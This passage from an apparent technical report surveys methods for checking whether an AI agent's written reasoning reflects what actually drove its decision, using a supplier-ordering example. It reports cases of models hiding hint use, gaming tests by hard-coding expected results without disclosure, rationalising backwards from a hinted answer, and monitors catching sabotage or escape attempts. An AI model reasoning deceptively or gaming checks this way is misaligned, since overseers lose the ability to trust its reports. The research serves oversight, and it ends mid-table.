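Rather than damage the reasoning, one can measure how much each step contributed as the model wrote it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a solution and had them complete it 50 times from that point. They counted how many completions reached the original answer. The importance of step a, added to the text s, is the change in that probability:

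importance(a) = P(original answer | s, a) − P(original answer | s)

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it suspected a mistake, in sentences so similar that a reader could hardly have told from the wording which one mattered. The first did not change the probability of reaching its final answer. The second led it to a sign error in the position of a point and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

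Other language models could not reliably tell which steps mattered either. The researchers called a step consequential if it durably shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points, and in one set of solutions only 1.8% of steps did. Models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurement. Training models specifically for the task improved their judgments, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that these trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. All the solutions were to mathematics problems, so the results may differ for business decisions. Even so, the results make it doubtful that an auditor can identify the decisive sentence in a chain of thought by reading it.

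Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories about moral disputes and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, because the hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. In such a case, even a sentence that mentions the hint has no effect on the answer. That reasoning would count as faithful in a hint test, but replacing it with filler would probably show that it was unnecessary.

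With this method, a logically essential step can still score zero if the model would almost certainly have written an equivalent step anyway. The method also takes a lot of computation. At 50 completions per step, analysing a chain of 300 steps takes 15,000 completions.

### Following information from prompt to answer

Each of these tests needs a specific hint or edit. In May 2026, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, proposed measures that do not. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, on their account, whatever in the prompt determines the answer should pass through the text, along the path P → C → A, and not reach the answer directly, along P → A. They derive three requirements:

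- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer. The remaining uncertainty H(A|C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once one knows the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing. The mutual information I(P; A|C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer. This requires an intervention, since a text can match the answer perfectly without having influenced it.

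To measure sufficiency, the researchers used a separate model to predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two, they blocked the answer's attention to either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how far its probabilities moved. The distance they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ r) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) log (p(a)/r(a))

which is zero when the distributions p and r are equal. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses B with probability 0.95 when it can attend to everything, 0.90 when it can attend only to its reasoning and 0.60 when it can attend only to the prompt. Blocking the prompt gives a divergence of about 0.02, and blocking the reasoning gives about 0.33. The answer then depends mostly on the reasoning. The researchers also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the numbers that represent each token, and compared the prompt's share of that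 sensitivity with the reasoning's.

One check of the measures compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as the judges did, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked the two in the opposite order. This is a weak check, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would put two models in the right order half the time. The divergence measure of completeness became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common after training. The sensitivity measures are more dependable, but ordinary customers can't use them because they require access to the model's weights.

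All three requirements can also hold when the text omits the cause. For example, the manager's line might make the agent write about price, and that paragraph then leads it to B. A reader can predict the order from the text, the prompt adds no information about the order beyond that, and replacing the paragraph might change the order, but the auditor doesn't learn about the email.

Jia and colleagues had more practical success using the idea in training. They kept the reward for correct answers but changed how reinforcement learning updated the weights. In their most consistent method, only reasoning token positions contributed directly to each update. Another method stopped answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update calculation.

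They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. With the modified updates, it mentioned the hint much more often. They then trained larger Gemma models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. All the models learned to cheat by storing the expected test results in a table. After ordinary training, they almost never disclosed this in their reasoning. Three of the four modified methods made them disclose it much more often.

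The effect also carried over to hints that were not in the training. A Qwen model trained on ordinary mathematics with the reasoning-only method followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained one, but in around 90% of those cases its reasoning showed traces of the hint. The method therefore makes a bad influence easier to see but does not reduce it. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. Only a developer can apply the method, so a customer would have to trust the provider's claim to have used it.

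### Hints that act without being named

A disagreement over hint tests centers on the case of the email that leads to a paragraph about price. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since a short text has to leave out most of what happens in a forward pass. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the relevant texts did not mention the hint. They then examined those texts with other measures.

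Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. A second measure was whether the model's answer changed after its weights were altered to erase the information in a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step whose erasure changed the answer. Gemma scored higher than the Llama models on the first measure but lower on the second.

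Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable. For the purchasing agent, an auditor would take the reasoning written with the manager's line in the prompt and insert it after a prompt without the line. If the agent now orders from B more often, part of the line's effect passes through the reasoning. They found such effects even when the text never named the hint, so reasoning that omits a hint can still influence the decision. This does little to reassure the auditor, because a paragraph about price that transmits the manager's preference is as misleading as one that has no effect on the order.

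Their third argument is that models often would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses named the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that named the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma reached almost 90% at k = 16. For hints in the metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast as evidence that the professor hint produces incomplete texts and the other hints produce unfaithful ones.

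The value at k = 16 can be high even if the rate per response is modest. If each response had a 13% chance of naming the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 independent responses would name it is 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 89%. The company placed its order based on one response, so it doesn't help the auditor that another might have mentioned the email.

### What unfaithful reasoning is still good for

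The measures give different results partly because people want different things from the text. Barez and colleagues want an explanation, and they conclude that a chain of thought cannot serve as one without further checks on whether it reflects the causes of the answer. They accept that it can help with communication and with spotting unwanted behaviour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, put more weight on spotting unwanted behaviour in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Young summarises METR's position as being that reasoning text can carry useful information even when it is unfaithful. Du and colleagues cite the same work as observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

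The two positions are largely compatible, since a reader can learn a lot from a model's stated reasoning without believing all of it. Elaborate misconduct is more likely than a routine choice to need written planning, so a company can trust the text more for catching such misconduct than for learning why the agent preferred one option over another.

To measure this kind of usefulness, one can test whether a reader of the text, usually another model, detects the behaviour in question. OpenAI reports results as g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

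g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

Suppose the auditor knows from reruns that the manager's line changed 100 orders and left another 100 unaffected. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every order scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin for each order scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

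Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that monitors did better when they could read everything the model had written. OpenAI's models also tended to be easier to monitor than the outside models tested when each ran at its highest reasoning setting on tasks without tools.

That was the position in December 2025. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability, with lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to Mowshowitz, monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape by GPT-6.2 Astra when they saw both its reasoning and its actions.

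### Why the tests cannot certify a single answer

All these scores are averages over many cases. If the agent mentions the manager's line in 40% of the orders that the line decides, its not mentioning the line in one order is only weak evidence that the line didn't affect that order. Test averages also may not apply to real purchases, because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that in a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

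The auditor can instead rerun the prompt for this one order many times, with and without the manager's line. Suppose the agent chooses B in 90 of 100 runs with the line and in 30 of 100 without it. The line clearly affects the agent's choice on this prompt, but the auditor wants to know whether it decided the order the agent actually placed.

In 100 hypothetical pairs of runs, both runs in a pair use the same random draws, but only one includes the line. With the line, 90 orders go to B, and without it, 30 do. At most 30 of the 90 would have gone to B anyway, so the line changed the outcome for at least 60. Only 10 pairs went to A with the line, so at least 20 of the 30 orders that went to B without the line must come from the pairs that also went to B with it. The line therefore changed the outcome for at most 70 of the 90. The probability that it changed the outcome of this particular order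 is between 60/90 and 70/90, or about 67% to 78%, even if the auditor knows both rates exactly. More runs would make the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range. The calculation also assumes that the provider still runs the model that placed the order, which the auditor can't establish from the answers.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose the prompt also contains a list that marks B as a preferred supplier, and either the list or the manager's line is enough to make the agent choose B. If the auditor deletes only the line, the agent still orders from B, so the line appears to have had no effect. The auditor would have to delete both to see a change. A prompt with 20 passages has 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) combinations of passages to keep or delete, and each would need repeated runs.

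## Comparing the text with the model's internal activity

An auditor who can record the model's activations can look for the email's influence in the run that produced the order, instead of inferring it from other runs. The simplest method predicts the model's answer from its activations. More detailed methods trace which parts of the prompt influenced the answer, or translate the activations into words.

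### Predicting the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one thing from a model's activations, such as which option the model will choose. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations h at a single token and computes

P(option) = softmax(Wh + b)

where training sets W and b, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model's own weights stay the same. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could train a probe on several hundred past orders to predict A or B, and then apply it after each sentence of the reasoning for the new order.

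In March 2026, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out how early a model's final answer can be predicted. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe predicted R1's final answer to general knowledge questions from MMLU only 31.85% of the time, where chance is about 28%. The researchers concluded that the model does not keep its current answer in the activations at every token. They had more success with an attention probe, which combines the activations from all the tokens so far:

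h̄ = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>, with α<sub>t</sub> proportional to exp(q · h<sub>t</sub>)

Training also sets q, which determines each token's weight. This probe averaged 87.98% accuracy over all points in the reasoning.

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of identifying the model's final answer before it finished reasoning. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, and they asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the answer that the text so far pointed to. On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could name the answer. In one case, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such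 text performative.

On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started at much lower accuracy and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose during the reasoning. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so GPT-OSS's reasoning on hard questions matched its activations less closely than R1's did.

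Part of the gap may arise because Gemini was told to give no answer unless the text showed a clear preference. With looser instructions, it might have found the answer sooner. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself gave its final choice when interrupted. Boppana and colleagues also stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident on MMLU questions, which kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even on hard questions R1 wrote much of its reasoning after it could already have answered.

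The text still carried some information about the model's uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, and these responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations and corrections per step as the others. But a written change of mind did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's output. If the purchasing agent writes "wait, delivery matters too", the auditor has some reason to think it was uncertain about the order, but can't assume it changed its mind at that sentence.

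Comparing two quotes is closer to an easy question than a hard one. Suppose the probe gives B a probability of 0.93 at the end of the prompt, before the agent writes about price. The agent then probably chose B before writing the paragraph about price. That paragraph could still be accurate, since the agent may have chosen B for its lower price, which it could read directly from the quotes. The probe shows when the answer was available but not what determined it. To find out what did, the auditor would have to remove the manager's line and see whether the probability at the end of the prompt falls.

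The auditor could train a second probe to detect whether the prompt contains a manager's preference. The probe would probably succeed, since the model has processed the email, but a network can represent a fact without using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

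### Tracing influence through the network

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which inputs and intermediate concepts contributed to one output token, and how strongly. A single activation in the original model usually responds to many unrelated things, so activations don't work well as the graph's concepts. Researchers therefore first build a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret.

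Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Researchers train a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, to give nearly the same output for the same input x:

f = TopK(ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b)), MLP(x) ≈ W<sub>dec</sub>f + c

The entries of f are the new features. They far outnumber the original activations, but ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK then keeps only the k largest. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each transcoder turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active for a given token. With so few active at once, many features respond to something a person can name, such as multiplication. Researchers name a feature by looking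 at the texts that activate it most.

The next step is to run the prompt through the replacement model and measure how the active features affect one another. If one holds fixed which positions the attention draws on, the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is

influence(s → t) = a<sub>s</sub> · (e<sub>t</sub> · J d<sub>s</sub>)

Here a<sub>s</sub> is how active s is, and d<sub>s</sub> is the list of numbers that s adds to the activations. J describes how the layers in between carry those numbers forward, and e<sub>t</sub> is the pattern that t responds to. If s has an activation of 2 and the term in brackets is 0.3, s contributes 0.6 to t. Software works backwards from the output token to the prompt to calculate these influences, and discards the weak ones. Zhao and colleagues kept the parts of the graph that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output.

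Suppose the auditor builds a graph for the token at which the agent names supplier B. Features for B's lower price add 0.5 to B's score, those for the manager's preference add 1.4 to B's score, and those for fast delivery add 0.9 to A's. B leads by 1.0, but A would lead by 0.4 without the manager's preference. These numbers are invented, but a real graph would have the same form, with hundreds or thousands of features.

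The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it. To do so, the auditor reruns the original model, subtracts what the manager features add to the activations and checks whether the agent now orders from A. If it still orders from B, the graph may have missed something. A graph could also help when the manager's line and a list of preferred suppliers are each enough to make the agent order from B, because it could show both contributing to that choice.

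Each graph covers only one token. If the email led the agent to write about price, the graph for "B" may show most of the influence coming from the paragraph about price. The auditor would need further graphs for the tokens in that paragraph to trace the influence back to the email. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a method that does this for selected tokens, combines the results into one graph per sentence, and compares these graphs with one built from the written reasoning.

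### Anthropic's two cases

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes an attribution graph of how the model adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others compute its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one and then added the tens, which is how people explain addition in the text it was trained on. The model evidently learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them.

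In the other case, the model wrote its reasoning before the answer rather than after it. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, a calculation it could not do reliably, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. According to the graph, the user's 4 had influenced the 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the hinted answer to a cosine that would produce it, then presented the calculation in the usual order.

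The email could produce the paragraph about price in much the same way. The agent might first settle on B because of the manager and then look for a respectable argument to support it. The text would then present price as the reason for choosing B, even though the agent brought up price because it had already chosen B. Deleting the email would show that it mattered, but a graph could also show where in the reasoning it had its effect.

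### Using graphs to find wrong steps

An expert needs a long time to interpret a graph, even for a short prompt. Zhao and colleagues automated part of the work with a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They treat the graph for each reasoning step as an execution trace and train a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. The classifier uses properties such as how many features are active, how strong they are, how they are distributed across the layers and how densely they are connected, but not what the features mean.

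These traces describe an approximate version of the model. They are not provable execution traces that a second party could use to check what the original model computed.

The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and school math problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem step by step, and the researchers discarded everything after the first mistake. For the first two tasks, they labeled the steps with both a program that checked the calculation and a larger Llama model, and kept only the steps on which the two agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model.

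The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Steps | Share of steps that are wrong | Best other method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

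The other methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its activations, including probes. CRV beat them all on each task, so the structure of the graph contains information about errors that they miss. But even on arithmetic, CRV would be hard to use in practice, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it also has to flag 37.09% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

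A classifier trained on one task also did poorly on the others. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best other method, and after training on logical expressions it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the scores on arithmetic and GSM8K back to about the level of the specialised classifiers. Errors seem to look different in each kind of task, so a company would need labelled examples from its own purchases.

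Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These interventions show that a feature the method identifies can cause an error, but two successful cases don't show how often such corrections work.

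CRV predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. In the supplier example, "B has the lower price" is true, so a perfect version of CRV would mark it correct even if price had nothing to do with the order. Graphs can provide evidence about both correctness and faithfulness, but checking faithfulness requires comparing what the features mean with what the text says, and CRV doesn't use the features' meanings.

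### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also translate activations into the model's own vocabulary instead of naming features one by one. The oldest such method, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. This skips the remaining layers, so the results for earlier layers are often poor.

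In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a more accurate version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the remaining layers with an average of their effect. Let h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the activations after layer ℓ at position t. The lens first measures how a small change in them affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over many texts:

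J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>, for t′ ≥ t

It then uses this average to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> · norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

where W<sub>U</sub> holds the weights that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and norm is its usual rescaling step. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-ranked tokens as the ones the model is poised to say.

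The calculation gives each token its own direction in a layer's activation space, and together these directions make up the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also describe a "workspace", a range of layers that holds content the model can put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) places it between 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

If the lens ranks "manager" and "prefers" highly while the purchasing agent is writing about price, the auditor has evidence that the email is active in the computation even though the text does not mention it. Comparing two runs would be more informative. The auditor could subtract the activations of a run without the manager's line from those of a run with it, then translate the difference into words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a suitable technique, approximating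 a direction as a combination of a few token directions. Neither result would prove that the email determined the order, because the model might be ready to mention the manager without being influenced by him. To test that, the auditor would still have to remove those directions from the activations and see whether the order changes.

The lens also has technical limits. It averages over many texts, so it describes what a pattern of activations usually leads the model to say, which may not hold for an unusual prompt. Each direction belongs to a single token, so an idea such as "preferred supplier" has no direction of its own. *U-Space* (2026) adds that the average is specific to one version of a model, so it has to be recalculated after each update to the weights.

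### A detector of unfaithful reasoning

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the J-lens to build a detector called VERITAS. They started with questions that each had a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought. They ran these texts through a model, divided each into five phases and averaged the activations in each phase. They then subtracted the unfaithful average from the faithful one to get a direction for each layer and phase. As reference points, they chose the five words whose J-space directions were closest to each direction, such as "provided", "statement" and "assess".

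For a new chain of thought, the detector measures how closely the activations match these directions at each layer and phase. It records where the match is strong, which words match and how the match changes from one layer or phase to the next. A simple classifier then estimates whether the reasoning is faithful.

Wang and colleagues also translated the written words into J-space and compared the path of the words with the path of the activations. On one set of questions, the two paths were more alike when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. This comes closest to a direct comparison of text and computation, but the classifier uses only the activations.

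The researchers tested the detector on BonaFide, a collection of responses to questions with misleading hints, and on four sets of questions from FaithCoT-Bench, for which experts had labelled the reasoning. Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful texts and the share of unfaithful texts that a method identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table shows the results using activations from Qwen3-4B.

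| Dataset | Texts | Model judge that sees only the text | Best other method | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 1,016 | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | 0.606 | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 389 | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | 0.444 | 0.552 | 0.641 |

VERITAS had the highest balanced accuracy on all five datasets and averaged 0.749, against 0.655 for the alternative with the best average. Its lead is smaller when it is compared with whichever alternative did best on each dataset, and its one-point lead on LogiQA could easily be due to chance. On three of the datasets, the best alternative was an ordinary probe. VERITAS had a similar average with Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.737.

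Wang and colleagues report that the detector kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when they trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on another. Guessing would score 0.5, which is already about 70% of the detector's average of about 0.72 on the four parts. Keeping 88% to 90% of that average would give a score of roughly 0.64, so the detector would lose more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

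The biggest problem is that, for most of the texts, the detector used activations from a model that had not written them. Ten models wrote the BonaFide texts and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues took the activations from Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B as these models processed the finished texts. Any difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning in these activations must therefore come largely from the question and the text, not from the computation that produced the text.

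The BonaFide labels support the same conclusion. The dataset contains only responses that followed the hint, and it labels the reasoning faithful if the text acknowledges following it. A careful reader could therefore determine the label from the text alone. The judges in the comparison did this badly, but they were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge might have matched the detector.

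If the auditor used VERITAS on the purchasing agent, it would give a probability that the reasoning is unfaithful, but it would not identify the email as the reason. High scores could help the auditor choose which of thousands of orders to examine with deletion tests or a graph, but a high score would be weak evidence about any one order.

### How much of the computation the methods capture

A probe is only meant to predict what it was trained to predict. Attribution graphs are meant to explain more of the computation, so what they leave out matters more. A transcoder's output differs slightly from that of the MLP it replaces, and these differences can add up across layers. If each of 32 layers preserved 98% of some signal, only 0.98<sup>32</sup>, or about 52%, would be left at the end. Real errors do not combine this simply, but the example shows how transcoders that each approximate their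 own layer well may together approximate the whole model poorly.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To make the graph for a prompt match the original run, its researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the error nodes have no readable meaning. If much of the influence on "B" comes from them, the auditor can't rule out that the email contributed. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases they published are among the more successful ones.

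The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information from the manager's line reached the order, but not why the model used that line rather than the delivery date. An auditor would need that explanation to judge whether the agent would favour managers' opinions in other purchases.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge related limits in their method, since its features are one possible way to divide up the activations and its influences are incomplete approximations. Another set of transcoders might produce a different graph for the same order. Two auditors could then disagree about the cause without either having made a mistake, unless an intervention on the original model settled the question.

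### The lack of a ground truth

To test a faithfulness detector, researchers need examples whose faithfulness they already know. But no program can check a statement like "I chose B because of its price" the way it can check whether 14 + 7 is 21. Researchers therefore use substitutes, each of which measures something slightly different.

Hint tests are one substitute, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise acknowledgments of hints and miss other kinds of unfaithfulness.

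FaithCoT-Bench uses human experts, who agreed closely with one another. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but they could all have judged an explanation honest and been wrong about what determined the answer.

Labels from other models are cheaper but less certain. Zhao and colleagues had people check about 700 steps of logic and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. The people agreed with the model's labels on 84.1% of steps and with one another on 87.3%. Since nearly all steps are correct, much of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 between people and the model and 0.42 among people. Faithfulness is harder to judge than arithmetic, and Du and colleagues found that models could not reliably identify from the text which steps had affected the answer. If a detector is trained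 on a model's labels, a high score may only mean that it makes the same mistakes as the model.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness, where the text reflects the computation that caused the answer, from observable faithfulness, where the reasoning is valid, based on evidence and consistent with the answer. They aim only for observable faithfulness and measure it with three models as judges. The agent's paragraph about price would score well on such a measure because B is cheaper, the quotes show that it is, and the order went to B. Anyone comparing published "faithfulness" scores needs to check which kind each score measures.

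Researchers can also train a model to behave in a known way and then test whether their tools detect the behaviour. They call the trained model a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* applies the J-lens to such a model to test whether the words it brings up predict the trained behaviour. For the supplier problem, one could train an agent to follow managers' preferences without ever mentioning them, then check whether probes, graphs and the J-lens detect the email's influence. Success would show that the tools can find this kind of influence, though a trained habit might be easier to detect than one that developed during ordinary training.

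### Who can use these methods

All these methods need the model's activations. A probe needs little else, and once trained it adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model. The J-lens and attribution graphs also need the weights, because they depend on how changes in one layer affect later ones. Attribution graphs take by far the most compute. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 high-end processors for a model with only 8 billion parameters, and they describe CRV as a scientific instrument that takes too much compute for routine checks.

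VERITAS is a partial exception because it can take its activations from an open-weight model that processes the finished text. A customer who receives the full chain of thought could therefore run it without the provider's help. But it would then measure how another model processes the explanation, while the auditor wants to know what happened in the model that placed the order. If that model is closed, the auditor still needs activations from the provider and grounds to trust them.

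## Checking a run by computing it again

An auditor who has the model's weights can recompute the activations instead of trusting the ones the provider supplies. For the order to supplier B, the provider would log the complete prompt, the sampling settings, the random seed and the text the agent wrote. The auditor would then run the same weights with the same prompt, settings and seed, and check whether the output matches the logged text.

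The repeat is faster than the original run because the auditor already has the whole reply. The provider had to generate it one token at a time, but the auditor can process all of it in a single forward pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same hardware often processes three to five times as many tokens this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, gives a speedup of up to 100 times for its own checks.

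### Why honest repeats can differ

Even if nobody has tampered with anything, the repeat may not match. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the standard 16-bit format, the numbers between 2048 and 4096 are 2 apart. The sum 2048 + 1 falls halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rounding rule sends it back to 2048. Therefore

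(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum into parts and add the parts in parallel. How they split it depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication. The choice of kernel depends on the software version, the type of GPU and the amount of data.

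The amount of data is the hardest of these to predict, because a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that a different batch size makes the kernels split their sums differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who consider varying server load the main reason the same prompt gets different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the same company in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times. It always chose the most probable token but produced 80 different texts.

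The numerical differences behind this are tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeats under the same conditions gave identical numbers, while changing the batch size on a GPU changed them by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. In a language model, such a difference matters only when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the reply can differ too. If the purchasing agent was almost evenly split between A and B, an honest repeat could end in an order to A.

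### Accepting small differences

One response is to accept a repeat that comes close enough. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a fingerprint of the activations. The method takes the last layer's activations at every 32nd token and keeps the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least, along with their positions. It encodes these as the coefficients of a polynomial, which reduces the fingerprint to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full last-layer activations of a small Llama model. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from data, would not work as the fingerprint because even the smallest rounding difference produces a completely different hash.

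To check a fingerprint, the auditor computes the activations again and compares the 128 values. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The auditor counts how many exponents differ and, where they match, measures how far apart the mantissas are.

Ong and colleagues set the limits by looking at honest runs. They generated text on one set-up and checked it on another, varying the type and number of GPUs and the software for attention. At most 28 of the 128 exponents differed, so they set the limit at 38. They then tried several substitutions:

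| Difference between the run and the repeat | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
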